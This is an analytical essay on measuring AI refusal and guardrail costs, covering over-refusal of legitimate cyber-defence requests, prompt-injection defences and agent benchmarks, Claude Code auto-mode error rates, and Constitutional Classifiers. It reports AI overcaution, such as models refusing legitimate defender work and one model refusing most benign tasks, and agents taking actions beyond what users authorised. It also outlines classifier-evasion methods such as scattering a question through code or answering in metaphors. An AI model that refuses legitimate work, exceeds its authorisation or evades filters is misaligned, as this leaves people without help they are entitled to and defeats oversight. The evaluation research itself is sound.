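Student teams at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so they have a legitimate reason to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) analysed 2,390 of the students' prompts and the responses from three models released in 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

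The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about analysing logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Saying that the work was authorised did not seem to reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. This could be because students were more likely to explain themselves when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues had such prompts rewritten without the statement. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

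The rewriting experiment is better evidence, but still weak. The published rates imply that only about 130 prompts mentioned authorisation, so the drop is about ten prompts. The researchers describe rewriting refused prompts, some of which would get an answer on a second try even if unchanged. Resending the originals would have provided a baseline. The rewriting could also change more than the mention of authorisation. In the paper's example, a tool "to train our cyber athletes" became one "to enhance our skills".

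The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for prompts that contain both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation. By the same calculation, that rate is based on about ten prompts.

The method of counting refusals adds more uncertainty. The researchers searched responses for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be misused for". In a check of 200 responses, this method found refusals in 50% and human readers found them in 35%, so the researchers called their rates upper bounds. But the method and the readers agreed on only 80% of responses, which, combined with those totals, implies 35 false alarms and 5 missed refusals. If the sample was chosen to be half flagged and half unflagged, 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones were real refusals. Applying those shares to the full data gives a refusal rate of 12.3%, almost exactly the published rate, because most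 responses were unflagged and the refusals missed among them offset the false alarms.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable than the total. An answer about an exploit is more likely to include a warning about misuse, and the search counts some of those warnings as refusals. This could exaggerate the gap between prompts with and without attack-related words, much as the wording of a safety prompt inflated refusals in Nutfullin and colleagues' tests. Miscounted warnings probably don't fully explain a difference as large as that between 43.8% for system hardening and zero for log analysis.

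It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes weakened answers. According to the paper, it combines outright refusals with vague answers that avoid useful detail. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for a wider audience, Campbell (2026) describes the same figure as outright refusals and says that counting weakened answers would raise it. A search for refusal phrases would miss many vague answers, so the summary is probably closer to what the researchers measured.

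### Who bears the cost

A low average refusal rate can hide refusals concentrated in one subject. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe questions (6.4%) in the original XSTest, but 13 of those 16 were about private facts concerning fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Those refusals do little harm to most people, but the same pattern in malware analysis or medicine would be much more serious for people who work in those fields.

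Campbell argues that this gives attackers an advantage, because they can switch to models without safeguards. Defenders can run such models too, and attackers who use the same commercial service also get refused. The argument is strongest for defenders whose employers allow only approved tools, and for those responding to an attack, who have no time to rephrase a request. Automated security agents may not be able to rephrase at all.

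In those cases, part of the harm falls on people who never use the model, such as customers whose data the defender is trying to protect. The company that runs the model may hardly notice, because security staff are a small share of its users and a slower response to an attack doesn't appear in its refusal statistics.

A lower refusal rate for one profession isn't necessarily better, since some requests in biology or security are dangerous whoever sends them. *RefusalBench* therefore includes 15 separate prompts that a model should refuse, with an expected refusal rate of at least 95% for a well-aligned model. With so few prompts, a model that refused all 15 could still have a true refusal rate as low as 82% on requests of that kind. The benchmark runs each prompt five times, which shows whether the model is consistent on those 15 but reveals little about other dangerous requests.

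## Blocked actions and lost work in AI agents

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer. An agent may take dozens of actions for a single request, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. Later actions usually depend on earlier ones, so one wrong block can waste the whole task. But the block may have almost no effect if the agent finds another legitimate way to do the same job. If a person has to approve each risky action, the approvals take time even when nobody blocks anything. Refusal rates don't measure these effects, so researchers who test agents usually count completed tasks.

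### One wrong block in a long task

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of benign actions, its errors are independent, and any block ends the task. An agent finishes a 50-step task without a wrong block with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the guardrail wrongly ends about 39% of these tasks. The same arithmetic applies to interruptions in a chat session, but with an agent the user loses the whole task.

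Many agents can recover from a block. If q is the false positive rate per action, n the number of actions and r the share of wrong blocks after which the agent finds another route, then

share of tasks lost = 1 − (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ.

If the agent recovers from 80% of wrong blocks, the same guardrail ends only 9.5% of 50-step tasks. Wrong blocks also tend to cluster in certain kinds of task, as they do among certain chat users. Developers therefore have to run complete tasks to find out how many a guardrail will end, because they can't calculate this from its false positive rate alone.

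### Task success and attack success

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined three measures that later tests of agents still use. Its benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel applications, and 629 attack cases that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. Task success without attack is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes. Task success under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success is the share of attack cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent can fail at both the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the last two measures don't have to add up to 100%.

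Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks when it is not under attack and 60 when it is, and 30 of 100 attacks succeed. A new defence stops the agent whenever it opens anything an outsider could have written. No attacks succeed now, but 70 of the 80 tasks the agent could do require reading such material, so it completes only 10. A report that gave only the attack success rate would show a fall from 30% to zero and leave out the lost tasks.

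One of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tested had a milder form of this problem. It ended the task whenever a classifier detected an injection, and its false positives substantially lowered task success. A tool filter worked much better, reducing attack success to 7.5%. It had the agent choose which tools it needed before reading any untrusted text. This worked because many of the benchmark's tasks only require reading, whereas the attacker's goals require writing or sending something. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that the filter would fail when an agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has started work.

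### CaMeL and open-ended tasks

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the whole plan in advance. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a program specifying which tools to use and when. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools. Text planted by an attacker may change the data the program handles, but it can't add a step to the program.

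According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Reporting the undefended baseline alongside the security result lets readers calculate that CaMeL lost about one in twelve of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

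The loss can be larger on other tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. They removed 29 of the 141 tasks because no agent could complete them as written. On the rest, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

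A model's own refusals can complicate these comparisons. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the model may associate the benchmark's environment with attacks, and they report its results both with and without the refusals. They also report that it completed 67 tasks (69%) without CaMeL. Because 52 refusals leave only 45 tasks, either at least 22 tasks count as both refused and completed, or the two figures come from different conditions.

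Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes defences that plan ahead look better than they are. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, and all of them do. For example, a payment may not go through until the agent fetches a one-time code from the user's inbox. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every outside instruction. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

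| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 (discards suspicious text) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (another injection filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Tool filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent (rules for each tool call) | 7% | 6% | 2% |
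| DRIFT (plans first, then checks changes to the plan) | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's 0% attack success rate is not evidence of security here, because the agent did nothing useful. The evidence for DRIFT is stronger, because it stopped nearly all the attacks while the agent still completed about half as many tasks as before.

PromptGuard2 shows why evaluations need to measure task success both with and without attacks. It doesn't seem to lower task success when there is no attack. But when it detects an injection, it discards everything the tool returned, including information the agent needs. Under attack, it lowered task success by 35 points and attack success by only 11.

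The over-blocking has several causes. Li and colleagues found that the tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but became essential later. Progent did not reliably write accurate rules for a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. PIGuard failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

CaMeL's zero may partly reflect the set-up. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output before CaMeL achieved reasonable task success. Even with that help, a program written in advance would probably fail many of these tasks. The share of tasks that require a change of plan is 6% in one of the two benchmarks and 100% in the other. A company considering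 CaMeL needs to know where its own users' tasks fall in that range.

AgentDyn also doesn't test whether agents could recover from a block by asking the user for help. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. In a real product, the user might have saved some of the lost tasks by answering a quick question.

The possible benefit of a defence is also smaller for newer models. The attack used in the main comparison succeeded against undefended GPT-5-mini only 0.4% of the time, so PIGuard could lower that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. Adding PIGuard also cut the model's task success from 65% to 18% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, so a stronger attack might reveal a larger benefit.

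### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes by default. Auto mode replaces most of those approvals with a classifier. It skips actions that only read, and edits to files within the project, which users can review and undo. The classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block, and a slower second stage that reconsiders anything the first one flags. Anthropic published these error rates:

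| Test set | Source | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls | Employees' real use of Claude Code | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 attempts to send out private data | Generated for the test | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

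The 17% miss rate is the most relevant but the least precise. It reflects about 9 misses in 52, so the true rate for actions like these could be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says such actions are hard to collect because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Without any approval step, all 52 actions would have gone ahead, and auto mode stops about 83% of them. The test set can't show whether auto mode misses more than a person who carefully checks every action, because some actions were included because an employee had refused them.

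If each checked action had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of tasks with 50 checked actions would contain at least one wrong block. Anthropic says Claude usually has to retry once after a wrong block. The company reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

Error rates per action also depend on which actions a company counts. OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second model reviews any action that would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. The second model reviewed 720 and denied 7, which is 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of the total. The agent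 found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to deal with all 720.

An independent test of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous about how much the agent was allowed to change. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others (20%). For actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70% and the wrongful block rate was 32%. These rates imply that the classifier never checked 51 of the 115 missed actions, so a better classifier would not have stopped them, though they still count as failures of auto mode as a whole. Because the test concentrates on cases where authorisation is hardest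 to judge, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but it shows that neither miss rate applies to all work.

A later test of prompt injections illustrates that a guardrail can get a perfect score while preventing very few attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against each of three Claude models. With all permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 5.8% with automatic review and 19% without it, but that review prevented far more attacks than auto mode did. The outside company that ran the test had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

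Willison (2026), the developer who named prompt injection, responded that he would like more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. This rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which is stronger evidence of inattention to the prompts, although a plan gives people more reasons to object than a single command does.

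Anthropic got better evidence by planting dangerous commands in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. One of the permission prompts each tester saw contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

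The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a full comparison would need each side's rate of wrong refusals on the same tasks.

People did much better in a study where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of these seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. This difference is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

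Yan also tested standing rules, which blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Under these rules, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user can be happy with an action they didn't request.

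The contrast with Anthropic's study suggests that people catch a larger share of bad actions when those actions are frequent. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were bad, and participants had just practised judging examples. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work with a coding agent.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. Habit is a plausible explanation, but reviewers may also have learned, correctly, which agents' code they could trust.

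Approving fewer actions by hand doesn't have to mean supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that, of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a person approving a prompt that didn't make the effects clear. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often either kind of approval leads to it.

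Approval by habit also makes people's decisions a poor standard for judging an automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues measured usability partly by how often OpenAI's reviewer approved requests that users had approved, and reported a rate of 99.1%. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working. If so, some of the reviewer's approvals repeat people's mistakes. OpenAI's separate tests on dangerous actions, in which the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, help address this problem.

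Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions per 10,000 would be harmful. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

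### What a count of blocked actions shows

The number of blocked actions measures how often a guardrail intervened, not how many harms it prevented or how many tasks were lost. A blocked harmful action might have failed anyway, or the agent might cause the same harm later in another way. Blocking a benign action might end the task, delay it by a few seconds or interrupt the user.

Repeated attempts can inflate a count of blocked actions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate that denied certain requests, and the gate recorded 11 denials. These came from 5 of 90 steps, all by one agent, which made the same attempt seven times. The gate therefore stopped that agent from crossing the boundary in at most five steps. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

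A count of zero denials can be just as uninformative. In one part of *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 test episodes with no denials. But it proposed no harmful actions even when unprotected, so the test couldn't measure how well the guard blocks them.

Companies sometimes present blocked actions as evidence of benefit. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Wrong blocks alone could produce that figure. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 benign actions each would include at least one wrong block. Some of Gusto's denials probably did stop something harmful, but someone would have to examine them to find out how many.

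A developer can measure how a guardrail affects an agent's work by running the same tasks with and without it, then comparing completed tasks, harmful outcomes and requests for human help. Comparing individual actions works less well for agents than comparing responses does for single prompts, because the two runs may have little in common after the first block. Labelling every block as right or wrong would not measure the effect on the task either. For example, the agent with the guardrail may take longer to reach the same result, and a count of blocks would not include the extra time.

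## Filters measured on live traffic

A company can easily count how often its filter fires on live traffic, but not how often it is wrong, because nobody has labelled those requests as harmful or harmless, as someone has for the prompts in a test set. Live counts still matter because a test set can't show what mix of requests users send. Anthropic has published such counts since 2025, first for a filter against weapons-related requests and then for Claude Fable 5, a model with much broader restrictions.

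### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes a pair of filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers start from a written list of forbidden and permitted topics, which they call a constitution (not the document that describes how Claude should behave). A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each topic, and the researchers vary these by translating, rewording and disguising them. They then train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer as the model writes it. The second updates its score with every token and can stop the answer partway through.

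The researchers paid outsiders to attack a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. Nobody found one that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

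The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Random refusals at that rate would barely slow an attacker, who could send the same question five times and have a 98% chance of getting past the filter at least once. So the prototype must have been selective, but it may have selected mostly by subject. A filter that refused nearly every question about chemistry or biology might have done just as well in the contest.

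An improved version, with rules covering the same kinds of weapon, refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more attacks than the prototype on a random tenth of the contest prompts, although participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

The same prompts succeeded 14% of the time against Claude with its ordinary safety training and no filter, a surprisingly low baseline, compared with 0.5% with both prototype classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filter, so even a full answer often contained little of the harmful information.

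The paper's best-known figures come from a third version, which covers only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. The model blocked 14% of these held-out jailbreaks without the filters and 95% with them. Attack success therefore fell from 86% to about 5%, a drop of 81 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points on the contest prompts. Most of that difference comes from the attacks chosen for the test, since the filters cut attack success by more than 90% in relative terms on both sets.

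Sharma and colleagues chose the filters' thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks the filters caught in the wider data set, so the test was not completely held out. This probably gave the filters only a small advantage, because there were just two thresholds and thousands of attacks. The filters caught more attacks and added fewer refusals than a larger model that screened requests using only written instructions or 32 examples. But the trained filters had far more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method.

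On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The 95% interval for a proportion that size is about 0.24% to 0.59%. The fall from 44% to 1.74% is a fairer measure of Anthropic's improvement. Comparing 44% with 0.38% would be misleading, because the chemical-weapons version covers a much narrower class of harm.

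Chemists would notice the narrower filter much more often than the average user:

| Material | Share flagged or additionally refused |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from the MMLU knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from users of another chatbot | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26% |

The filters also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on a sample of live exchanges averaging about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Both classifiers were the same size, and about 97% of the text they processed was input that the main model also had to read. The same filters would add proportionally less on a service with short questions and long answers, because generating text costs more than reading it.

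### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of beating the original design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a question through a long computer program and have the model reassemble them, or have the model answer in metaphors that look harmless to a classifier that can't see the question.

Both methods also made the model less useful to the attacker. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two attacks of this kind. A successful jailbreak therefore doesn't necessarily give an attacker the full ability of the undefended model.

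The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. To save money, they then added a cheap first check. In the final system, this check is a linear probe that reads the main model's activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide on those exchanges.

| System | Computing, relative to previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
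|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without affecting users. This is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list in their own table for the previous generation. They instead compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which gives a cut of 87%. The final system refused more traffic than either of the two intermediate ones.

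The 2025 figure is a poor baseline for other reasons too. It was measured with different rules and a different model, and it came from a sample of conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each conversation had eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would include a refusal, so the change of unit could account for the entire difference.

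The choice of baseline matters less for the savings in compute. The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which itself used more compute than the previous generation. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. Part of the reduction came from using a newer model. The sequence of two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but updating the larger classifier to a newer model had already produced a threefold saving.

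The evidence for better security is weaker. If the final system and the previous generation were equally vulnerable, and each serious jailbreak were an independent discovery, there would be about a 15% chance of the final system having at most one of the 14. The test questions, payments and guarded models also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though with substantial effort.

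Even the refusal rates were hard to match in advance. The researchers set both the previous generation and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused nearly twice as much as the other. They also found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, a difference that an average over all traffic would largely hide.

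### Fable 5's trigger rate

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

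Anthropic had given the classifiers a wide safety margin, and it reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a trigger rate, not a false positive rate, because it also includes sessions in which the filter correctly caught something. If π is now the share of sessions containing a request that the policy means to block, s the share of those in which the filter fires, and q the share of other sessions in which it fires, then

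trigger rate = πs + (1 − π)q.

Suppose 45 of 1,000 sessions include a fallback. If 30 of them involved hacking tasks that the policy prohibits, and no other session did, the filter was wrong in 15 of 970 benign sessions, or 1.5%. If the policy allows everything in all 45, the filter was wrong in 4.5% of sessions. Anthropic could truthfully report "less than 5%" in either case.

The trigger rate still gives a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, because a filter can't wrongly flag more traffic than it flags in total. But Fable's 5% is a share of sessions, each of which may contain many requests, while the earlier filter's 0.05% is a share of single queries. Fable's filters also covered many more subjects. The two rates therefore don't show that Fable's filters were a hundred times stricter.

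The average was a poor guide to what some users experienced. Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back, so a biologist could encounter the filter constantly while an accountant never saw it. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher at the Gates Foundation. He wrote that Fable fell back on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". A single bug report can't show how common this was.

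The trigger rate can also fall without any improvement to the filter. If biologists give up on Fable and ask another model, their requests no longer trigger fallbacks. A company could check for this by following the same group of users over time, or by running the old and new filters on the same stored requests.

### Blocking one technique

Three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access from July 1.

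The 99% catch rate is for one technique that the company had specifically trained the filter to block, not for new ones. Anthropic also said that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Readers therefore know roughly how well the filter catches that technique, but not how often it wrongly flags requests from programmers, who probably far outnumber the people using the technique.

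The benefit was also small compared with what an attacker could do without Fable. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 also answers requests after a fallback, so a fallback would prevent the demonstration only if Opus's own safeguards intervened.

The change may still have had benefits that the "over 99% blocked" figure doesn't measure. It was part of the company's response to the dispute that had kept the model offline, and a technique that reveals ordinary vulnerabilities might later reveal more serious ones.

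### Reductions without rates

In its August update, Anthropic reported that a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a query is sent to a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. The baseline was the launch filter, which the company says blocked almost all biology queries. If that filter sent 95% of them to the weaker model, an 85% cut would leave about 14%. The same cut from a starting rate of 10% would leave 1.5%.

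The reduction probably helped people asking about lab results or school biology a great deal. It helped professional researchers much less. The new classifier still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic considers those subjects dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. A vaccine researcher would see such a fallback as a mistake, but it would not count as a false positive under the company's policy.

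The fallback model had also improved, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so even a user who got as many fallbacks as before would have received better answers. A full measure of the change would therefore compare the number of fallbacks and the quality of answers to the same biology questions in June and August. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement doesn't give a rate.

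Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5's filter had also become stricter for coders on June 30, so the size of the reduction depends on which version of that filter was the baseline.

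tbreak also reports that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on "benign elementary biology and medical questions". That is the same percentage as in August but attached to a narrower set of requests. If the August cut covered all biology, the cut for elementary questions should have been larger than 85%, because fallbacks on advanced research had largely continued. One of the descriptions may be loose, or the two figures may come from different tests.

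Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 helps separate wanted from unwanted blocks. For requests to find vulnerabilities, it gives one block rate for source code, where the work mostly helps defenders, and another for compiled programs, where it more often helps attackers. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5. But the requests came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample may under-represent requests the probes missed.

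### What OpenAI and Google measure

OpenAI's biology filter also has two tiers, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. A fast classifier first identifies content about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines that content. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter similarly starts with a probe that escalates anything related to cybersecurity. In systems like these, the first tier's trigger rate mostly measures how often users raise the subject. It is not an error rate, and it is not comparable to the final refusal rate of another company's filter.

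That count could still be useful. Suppose the first tier classifies 2% of requests as biology, and the second tier blocks 0.5% of all requests, all of them about biology. The filter then blocks a quarter of biology requests, which is far more informative for a biologist than the overall 0.5%.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used labelled test sets, so they could report error rates and separate ordinary coding prompts from benign security prompts. Those rates don't show how common each kind of prompt is in live traffic. Anthropic's session rate reflects the live mix, but it combines all subjects and doesn't separate correct decisions from errors. If a company published both kinds of measurement, prospective customers could estimate how often the filter would interrupt their own work.

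### One model, two levels of safeguards

Comparing Fable with Mythos is an unusually good way to measure how the safeguards affect performance. The two models have identical weights, so any difference in performance comes from the safeguards or from chance. Mythos keeps its safety training and some filters, so it is not completely undefended, but it is a much closer baseline than an older model would be.

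The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. For the previous version, the scores were 45% and 42%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the 5.1 gap would run from just above zero to about 10 percentage points. Fable also scored lower in the previous version, which makes a real loss in performance more likely, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

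A good fallback model also limits how large this gap can get. Opus 5 completed 52.3% of the tasks by itself, so sending every task to it would have lowered the completion rate by only about 9 points. The observed gap of 5 points is more than half of that. The safeguards may have affected many tasks, or interrupting an agent halfway through may have lowered completion more than giving the whole task to a weaker model would have. Sampling error could also explain a good part of the gap.

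In the system card's summary table, Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark with separate scores for the two versions. Those scores are a poor guide to how much the safeguards reduce performance in biology, where Anthropic intended them to have a much larger effect. For many of the life-science tests, the card reports the performance of Mythos, which most users can't access.

The benefit of the safeguards is clearest in hacking tests. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic didn't report a separate result for Fable 5.1. It reasoned that Fable would perform almost exactly like its fallback model, Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently across the cybersecurity tests.

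The company ran such tests for Fable 5 with the safeguards on, and the model made no progress. But the system in those tests refused flagged requests, whereas for most users Opus 4.8 answers them instead. The result therefore shows that the filter kept Fable 5 from working on the task, but a user might still get help from Opus 4.8. The tests also didn't include any attempts to evade the filter.

Anthropic tested evasion separately. A programme that paid outsiders for jailbreaks produced no universal one in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner found that Fable complied with no harmful single-turn requests, even with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques applied. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak despite having only brief access. Its result deserves more weight than the short access suggests, because the 30 techniques were already public when Anthropic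 built the filter.

### Refusals scored as failures

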